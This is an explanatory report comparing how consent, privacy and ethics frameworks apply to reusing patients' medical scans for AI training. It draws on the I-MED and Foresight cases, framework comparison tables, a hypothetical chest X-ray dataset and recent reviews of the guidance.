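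The government has meanwhile changed the rules for the GP data. In November 2025, doctors' representatives warned that using the pandemic data for other research without asking patients could damage trust, according to Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). The health department replied that it would share data only where a patient had given explicit consent. In February 2026, the health secretary issued new directions. The data could previously be shared only for Covid-19 research, but NHS England must now also provide them for other health research that meets certain conditions, according to its *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026). If a patient lacks the capacity to decide, a family member or someone else may advise that the patient would have wanted to take part.

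These directions would not authorise another project like Foresight, because almost none of the 57 million people had agreed to join a study. They also support the doctors' reading of the original arrangement, because the government would not have needed new directions if the 2020 ones had allowed general medical research.

The doctors did support some wider research on GP records. Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research* reports that the BMA fully supported expanding OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing anonymised GP data, to research beyond Covid-19. In that case the profession's representatives knew about the new purpose and had agreed to it. As of late 2026, Foresight remains paused, and medConfidential says the researchers have not submitted it to NHS England's advisers for approval.

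### Why de-identification settled only one dispute

| | I-MED | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fewer than 30 million imaging studies and their reports | Coded health records of about 57 million people |
| Consent | None | None |
| Ways to refuse | OAIC describes none | A Type 1 objection kept out GP records; the national opt-out did not apply |
| Where training took place | With the developer, under contract | In NHS England's secure environment |
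| Main dispute | Whether the scans still identified patients | Whether permission for Covid-19 research covered the model, and who could decide |
| Result | Inquiries closed without action | Project paused |

Australia's Privacy Act limits the use of data for a new purpose, but it covers only personal information. Once the commissioner accepted that the scans were not personal information, I-MED no longer had to show that AI training was related to patient care.

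In England, the Covid-19 limit also came from the health secretary's directions, the data sharing agreement and commitments to the GPs who had supplied the data, all of which still applied after names were removed. NHS England's advisers applied the limit to all eight other projects without first asking whether the records identified anyone. So even if the data were anonymous, as NHS England said, letting the Foresight team use them could still have been wrong.

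I-MED could have faced the same difficulty if its scans had come from independent hospitals that had agreed only to lung cancer research. The OAIC might still have found that the scans were not personal information, but the hospitals could have complained that I-MED had broken their agreement. A company that asks a hospital for old X-rays should therefore check where the hospital got them and on what terms, even if the X-rays no longer carry any identifiers.

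Foresight had the stronger technical safeguards, since no company received the data and the model never left NHS England's control. Those safeguards did not make up for a missing approval, but they made the pause effective because NHS England could stop all work by closing the researchers' access. If the OAIC had found against I-MED, another company would already have had the scans for more than two years, and the regulator would have had to decide what to do about a model trained on them.

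## One chest X-ray dataset under every framework

The frameworks' rules for the hospital with 100,000 chest X-rays differ greatly, but comparing them requires a few more facts. Suppose the hospital never told its patients about research. It removes everything on HIPAA's Safe Harbor list from the images and reports, gives each patient a random code and keeps the key. It then sells copies under a private contract to a company in the same country, which plans to train a model on them and sell it as a diagnostic product.

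### The verdicts

The first table covers patients' control over their scans. WHO's AI principles and the AI Act do not settle what control patients have, and STANDING Together recommends only that the hospital disclose what it did, so these three appear only in the second table.

| Framework | Must the hospital ask or tell patients? | When do the scans stop counting as theirs? | Who approves? | Can a patient withdraw? |
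|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | Unclear for scans from ordinary care | When nobody can re-identify them; no threshold | Ethics committee | No clear rule for old scans |
| Taipei | Ask, unless a national law allows another procedure | When they are non-identifiable; no definition | Ethics committee | Yes, while the scans are identifiable |
| CIOMS | Offer an informed opt-out or get a waiver | Never entirely | Ethics committee | Yes, under an opt-out, while the key exists |
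| HIPAA | Neither | Once they meet Safe Harbor | Nobody | No |
| Common Rule, if it applies | Neither, if researchers cannot get the key | When researchers cannot readily identify anyone | Nobody | No |
| GDPR | Tell; ask if national law requires it or consent is the legal basis | Perhaps for the company, but not for the hospital | Depends on national law | Often, by objecting |
| European Health Data Space, from 2029 | Neither, but patients may opt out | When they are anonymous under the GDPR | Health data access body | Yes, except from permits already issued |
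| Australia's Privacy Act | Neither, if nobody is reasonably identifiable | When nobody is reasonably identifiable | Nobody | No |
| Royal College of Radiologists | Ask, because the recipient is a company | When there is no reasonable prospect of identification | Ethics committee | No rule |
| Canadian Association of Radiologists | Ask for broad consent, or use an alternative | When they are anonymous | The hospital, as the patients' proxy | Depends on the type of consent |
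| Seven-society statement | Depends on national law | No clear point | Depends on national law | Left open |
| Stanford | Tell, for instance on a website | Once care has ended, though privacy duties continue | The hospital | Not necessarily |
| FUTURE-AI | Ask before collecting details such as ethnicity | No rule | Ethics committee, for those details | No rule |

The second table covers money, diversity and responsibility.

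| Framework | May the company pay? | Must anyone check diversity? | Who answers for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | No rule on price | No | Everyone doing the research |
| Taipei | Yes, if patients know about the commercial use | No | A qualified professional in charge of the database |
| CIOMS | No ban | No | The custodian, for access and the key |
| WHO's AI principles | No rule | Yes | The developer, during development |
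| HIPAA | Yes | No | The hospital, until it has de-identified the scans |
| Common Rule | No rule | No | Nobody, if the scans fall outside the rule |
| GDPR | No ban | No | The hospital, and the company if it can identify patients |
| European Health Data Space | A permit gives access, whatever the company offers | No rule | Anyone who misuses the data |
| AI Act | No rule | Yes, from August 2028 | The developer |
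| Australia's Privacy Act | No rule | No | Whoever discloses personal information unlawfully |
| Royal College of Radiologists | No rule | No | The radiologist, for any remaining identifiers |
| Canadian Association of Radiologists | No recommendation | The hospital weighs fairness between groups | The hospital |
| Seven-society statement | Unsettled, but not for exclusive access | Yes | Left to future rules |
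| Stanford | Only the cost of extraction | No | The hospital and every recipient |
| STANDING Together | Yes, if the hospital discloses competing interests | Yes | No rule |
| FUTURE-AI | No rule | Yes | No rule |

Only the Declaration of Taipei requires consent here as a general rule, although the British radiologists recommend it for companies and the Canadian ones list it among several options. HIPAA settles all seven questions, but it gives patients no say once the hospital has removed the identifiers. The AI Act is the only binding law in the tables that requires a check on diversity, and the developer has to do it, so the hospital could supply an archive with hardly any patients from some ethnic groups and leave the company to discover the gap.

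### If the scans were head CTs

If the dataset held head CTs instead of chest X-rays, the result would change mainly under HIPAA, because a face reconstructed from a scan may count as an image comparable to a photograph. Researchers therefore commonly remove faces before sharing head scans, according to *Can I have your data?* (Jwa, Norgaard and Poldrack, 2025), a guide to sharing brain scans. The hospital would have to remove the faces too or hire an expert to assess the risk.

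The company would also find it harder to argue under the GDPR that the scans were anonymous in its hands, because named photographs are easy to find. Taipei and CIOMS would apply as before, since both already covered the coded X-rays.

The frameworks would still disagree if faces were removed. *The Multicentre Acute ischemic stroke imaGIng and Clinical data (MAGIC) repository* describes a collection of stroke patients' scans and clinical records. The team left out anyone who had refused the use of their routine data, deleted identifying details from the file headers and altered the faces in the scans. It gave each patient one code linking their scans and records.

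The Zurich investigators sent their local ethics committee a short description of the project, and the committee consulted its counterparts in Basel and Lausanne. They concluded that Switzerland's Human Research Act did not cover the project, so the Swiss hospitals needed no ethics approval. Under CIOMS, the same collection would have needed committee approval because of the code.

### If the hospital published the scans

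HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule does not depend on who receives the files, so the hospital could post the X-rays on a public website. If the hospital had relied on an expert instead, the expert would have to treat everyone with internet access as a possible recipient and would probably not allow exact dates.

The GDPR verdict would change more, because the hospital could hardly claim that the X-rays were anonymous to everyone who might download them. The British guidance allows coded images to be shared only under contract, which rules out open downloads. The Stanford framework would require users to identify themselves.

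Payment would no longer matter, because any company could take the files for free. Withdrawal would have little effect, since the hospital could delete its own copy but not copies others had downloaded.

Adebamowo and colleagues call for a new ethical check when a change is hard to reverse. Publication clearly qualifies, and so does commercial use, so the original contract would also need a check. They propose that the team write a one- or two-page statement naming the weakest part of its justification and a safeguard for it. For X-rays taken without any notice about research, the weakest part is probably permission. A public notice or a limit on later uses might address that, but better records of where the files came from would not.

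### If the company were abroad

HIPAA's rules for de-identified X-rays would be the same if the company were abroad. The Declaration of Taipei would require the hospital to tell patients about the transfer when asking for their consent. The GDPR lets data move freely within the European Economic Area but sets extra conditions for transfers outside it.

Even within Europe, the hospital would have to follow more than one set of rules. *New implementation of data standards for AI in oncology* reports that partners in EuCanImage, a European cancer imaging project, faced different national laws, ethics reviews and internal procedures at each institution.

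Data de-identified in America may still be personal data when transferred to Europe. Jwa and colleagues write that brain scans de-identified under Safe Harbor would at best count as pseudonymised in the EU, and would therefore still be personal data. Their article appeared in March 2025, six months before *EDPS v SRB*. Since that ruling, the scans may not be personal data for every European recipient.

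International sharing is also slow. One of the article's authors led a project that requested brain scans of 782 people from seven sites in North America and Europe. Based on that experience, Jwa and colleagues advise researchers to allow eight months on average, and up to 24 if they need more data or corrections.

Payment would be a harder question if the hospital were in a poorer country. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence*, a paper on children's imaging, calls for safeguards against using poorer countries' scans to build expensive tools that mainly benefit richer ones. It describes the RAD-AID Friendship Data Trust, a non-profit scheme through which hospitals in poorer countries can share anonymised data. The trust looks for developers willing to give those hospitals their software for free. That could help patients more than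 a single payment would, provided the hospital has the equipment and staff to use the software. But this arrangement is hard to fit into the Stanford framework, which lets hospitals recover only their costs.

### If some patients were children

Ten years of chest X-rays will almost certainly include some from children who are now adults. Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, custodians of a database that stores data from people who could not consent should make reasonable efforts to ask for their consent once they can give it. A hospital that kept the key linking X-rays to patients could try to contact them, but one that had deleted it would have no simple way to identify them. HIPAA would require nothing more than it does for adults.

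The paper on children's imaging points out that parental consent may not reflect what a child will later want, especially for long-term storage and secondary use. A parent who agreed to research on a two-year-old's X-ray could not have known how the child would feel at 18 about a company using it.

### Scope, strictness and conflict

Many of the differences in the tables are differences of scope. HIPAA limits what the hospital may disclose, while the AI Act sets standards for the developer's training data. A project can satisfy both, but someone may mistakenly treat compliance with one as compliance with the other.

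Adebamowo and colleagues illustrate this with an invented project in which five hospitals train a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without moving any records. Each hospital can show exactly where its data came from and who had access. But the hospitals define sepsis differently, so their labels are inconsistent, and the privacy measures, though good, were not designed to detect that. The smaller hospitals also have little influence over how the network will use the model or share any revenue. The reviewers allow development to continue in stages but do not allow full deployment. They also require each hospital to check its labels, and they bar outside commercial use until they have reconsidered permission.

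If a consent form promises that researchers will never share the data, sharing a non-identifiable copy does not violate the Common Rule. But Jwa and colleagues argue that the researchers still have an ethical duty to keep that promise, and that sharing would probably violate the study's protocol. The hospital should therefore check its old admission forms even if American law no longer covers the X-rays.

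Accountability also differs mainly in scope. The British guidance holds a radiologist responsible for identifiers left in an image, and the AI Act holds the developer responsible for the quality of its data. Neither settles who is responsible if a doctor relies on the finished model and misses a collapsed lung. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, finds agreement that the people who produce and sign a clinical report are responsible for it, but local rules determine which of them is responsible. *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound* argues that existing law does not clearly divide responsibility between doctors, developers and equipment suppliers.

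Two frameworks differ in strictness when they cover the same issue and one requires more. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a surgical society's white paper, gives the example of de-identified data, which HIPAA does not restrict but the GDPR may still cover.

Neither Safe Harbor nor the Common Rule is stricter in every respect. Safe Harbor requires the removal of exact dates, which the Common Rule does not specifically require. But under the Common Rule, coded data count as non-identifiable only if the key has been destroyed or an agreement, policy or law keeps it from the researchers. A hospital covered by HIPAA must keep the key to itself anyway. Many universities are not covered by HIPAA, though Jwa and colleagues report that brain researchers widely use the Safe Harbor list because it is simple. A university outside HIPAA could remove all 18 kinds of identifier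 and still have identifiable data under the Common Rule if nothing prevented the release of the key to the researchers.

Two requirements are in real conflict when meeting one prevents meeting the other. The Stanford framework would let the hospital charge only its costs, but two British doctors who wrote about AI in the NHS want it to charge what the data are worth, and it cannot do both. The laws in the tables rarely forbid something that another law requires. Most of the real conflicts are between guidance documents or between two aims in the same document.

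### Following the strictest rule

Researchers who work under several frameworks are often advised to follow the strictest one. This often works well when one framework is stricter than another. If the foreign partner's law requires ethics committee review and the hospital's national law does not, a committee's review will satisfy both. A contract that forbids re-identification is worth having even where the law does not require one. These steps take time, but they do not make any other duty harder to meet.

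The advice fails when the hospital has to decide what to do with the key. The strictest way to protect privacy is to delete it, so that nobody can use it to trace an X-ray back to a patient, but patients have the most control if the hospital keeps it and can remove their X-rays on request. Taipei allows either, as long as patients know that anonymisation ends their right to withdraw.

The hospital cannot fully anonymise the released images and also fully honour withdrawals. Once it deletes the key, it can remove a patient's images only by matching the release against its original archive. If it can do that, it can still identify the patients, so the images are not anonymous in its hands.

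For chest X-rays, keeping the key is probably the better choice while the company is training its model. Deleting it gives limited protection against hospital staff, who still have the original images and can match them to the company's copies, and the company never has the key anyway. Keeping it lets patients change their minds before training ends. The argument is weaker for an old research collection whose originals no longer exist, because the key may be the only practical way to identify anyone in it.

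Strict consent rules can also make a dataset less diverse. Suppose the archive covers 45,000 patients, of whom 1,800 (4%) belong to one ethnic group. The hospital writes to everyone, and 60% of the other patients agree but only 30% of this group. The group's share of the dataset falls to about 2%, or 540 people. If 1% of the group had a collapsed lung, the number of those cases drops from 18 to about five. By following the strictest consent rule, the hospital would have made it much harder for the company to meet the AI Act's standard for representative data. Removing the details needed to check fairness, in order to protect privacy, would also make that standard harder to meet.

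An opt-out with a well-publicised deadline would probably reduce both problems, because people who ignored the letter would stay in the dataset and the hospital could delete the key afterwards. But this is a compromise between the rules, and it would not meet the Declaration of Taipei's requirements unless a national law allowed it.

People also sometimes get the strictest rule wrong. Walsh, Stogiannos and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI practice and AI education are central to AI implementation*, call patients "data owners" and write that all organisations should obtain informed consent before using patients' data to train AI. They cite the seven-society statement, which is mistaken about ownership and consent under the GDPR.

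### What reviews of the guidance have found

Walsh and colleagues did a rapid review, which skips some steps of a full systematic review to save time. They searched six databases and Google Scholar for literature in English, published between 2012 and January 2023, on AI in European radiology and radiography. They also searched the websites of professional societies. The 19 papers they found on ethics covered similar principles for radiologists and radiographers, including privacy, fairness, testing on outside data and human oversight.

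They also write that a single approach to AI ethics in health care "is proving too challenging", which has left the guidance fragmented. The review predates the AI Act and the European Health Data Space and excluded literature from outside Europe. One of its authors, Adrian Brady, had also worked on the seven-society statement, which the review praises for its unified guidance. That doesn't make the praise wrong, but an outside reviewer might have noticed the statement's mistake about ownership.

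The most recent comparison specific to imaging is *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* by Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026). In April and May 2025, they searched the databases of international organisations and the EU for rules and recommendations on AI that diagnoses from images. They then followed the documents' references until they found nothing new. They listed at least 42 documents and sorted them into five themes: data, reliability, comprehensibility, disclosure and usability.

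They found that the rules for image-based diagnosis were largely the same as those for medical AI in general. The international texts they identified were all voluntary except the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding human rights treaty with no provisions specific to scans.

Parchmann and colleagues think general rules are inadequate because images create particular technical problems. They cite a model that detected Covid-19 pneumonia on X-rays with 96.51% accuracy, which fell to 10.13% after researchers altered the images to mislead it. Other Covid-19 models relied on text markers and patient positioning, and did much worse at another hospital. Methods that vary widely in how well they work could all meet a general requirement for "appropriate" accuracy or security.

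These are good reasons for better technical standards, but weaker ones for a separate law on imaging. Parchmann and colleagues acknowledge that other medical AI is also vulnerable to cyberattacks. Differences between hospitals can also cause errors in models that use blood tests or written records.

The review also gives little attention to patients' control. None of its five themes is consent, and its definition of a diagnostic system assumes pseudonymised data, so it does not examine when scans stop being personal. Only one researcher screened the documents, which were all in English. The search predates *EDPS v SRB* and the 2026 changes to the AI Act, and it did not cover national law, which contains many of the rules on consent.

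Joshi, Baisil and colleagues (2026), in *AI ethics in Indian healthcare*, looked at national law, comparing 15 Indian and international documents on privacy and security in AI diagnosis. Three researchers extracted the information and two others settled disagreements. They registered their plan in advance but did not formally assess the quality of the documents. They describe their screening process as "notionally employed", which makes it unclear how closely they followed it. They accepted only documents from 2018 onwards, which excludes both the Taipei declaration and the current CIOMS guidelines.

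India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 sets a high standard for consent but lets organisations use data without it for certain purposes, including health services during an epidemic or another threat to public health. The act does not settle whether this exception covers training AI models, but in Joshi and colleagues' main example, a health authority could arguably use it to train a tuberculosis model on millions of records. If the exception applies, an Indian hospital might not need consent to use its chest X-rays for a tuberculosis detector but might need it to use the same X-rays for a collapsed lung detector.

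Pant and colleagues compared 16 documents for their Norwegian guideline. One author searched the Norwegian and EU legal databases, senior authors added documents they knew from experience, and a practising lawyer checked the interpretation. This makes their advice on how the laws fit together more reliable than that of a review based only on published papers, but another team might have chosen different documents.

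These four reviews compared the texts of the guidance and did not test whether following it led to better decisions. A hospital with clear guidance can still make a bad decision if its ethics committee is overworked or its leaders want the company's money.

### One standard for imaging, or several

Proposals for a single standard differ. Parchmann and colleagues want binding international rules for image-based diagnostic AI, with particular attention to security. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* calls for aligning HIPAA, the GDPR and laws such as India's so that trials can run in several countries. The paper on children's imaging calls for agreed standards for de-identifying, sharing and using scans. The thyroid ultrasound review notes that no common mandatory specification covers the storage, transmission and reuse of imaging data for research,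 and that many published papers do not fully report ethics approval and consent.

Researchers who work across borders have the strongest practical reason to want one standard. *Building trust and privacy in cross-border health data sharing*, a review of European cancer imaging research, argues that the GDPR has not made access to large datasets lawful and efficient in practice, and that researchers repeatedly face legal processes that are too complex and slow. These delays can also harm patients if a company gives up on collecting scans from several countries and trains its model on scans from only one.

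But the GDPR is already a common law for the whole EU, so its problems are also evidence against expecting too much from a single standard. Countries have added their own conditions, and hospitals have their own committees and procedures. The institutions that apply the rules also vary. *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* reports that 12 of the 27 EU countries had adopted a framework for governing health data. In northern Europe, a group that includes some non-EU countries, eight of ten had one, compared with two of seven in western Europe.

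Joshi and colleagues argue for several standards and favour "situated ethics", meaning rules that take account of local conditions. A consent process designed for Europeans may give little protection to an Indian patient with limited literacy and no reliable internet access, and some public health decisions in India rest more on the community than on the individual. These are good reasons to vary how people are informed and asked for consent. They are less convincing as reasons to give patients in poorer countries weaker protection, though a company looking for cheap data might use them to justify it.

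Lutz de Araujo and colleagues take a position between the two. They want governance designed for imaging because scans are stored in separate archives, may have names printed in the image and can contain traces of the equipment that identify the hospital. But they intend their recommendations to work alongside different national laws. Some of them hold shares in Segmed, an imaging-data company that would benefit from easier sharing, though their technical points are sound.

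The case for a single standard is strongest where the differences serve no obvious moral purpose, such as whether software deletes an examination date or shifts it by 37 days. A shared rule on dates would make it easier for researchers to combine scans from different hospitals. A shared rule on consent, however, would require choosing between the Declaration of Taipei and CIOMS on the moral question of whether a patient's silence can ever count as agreement.
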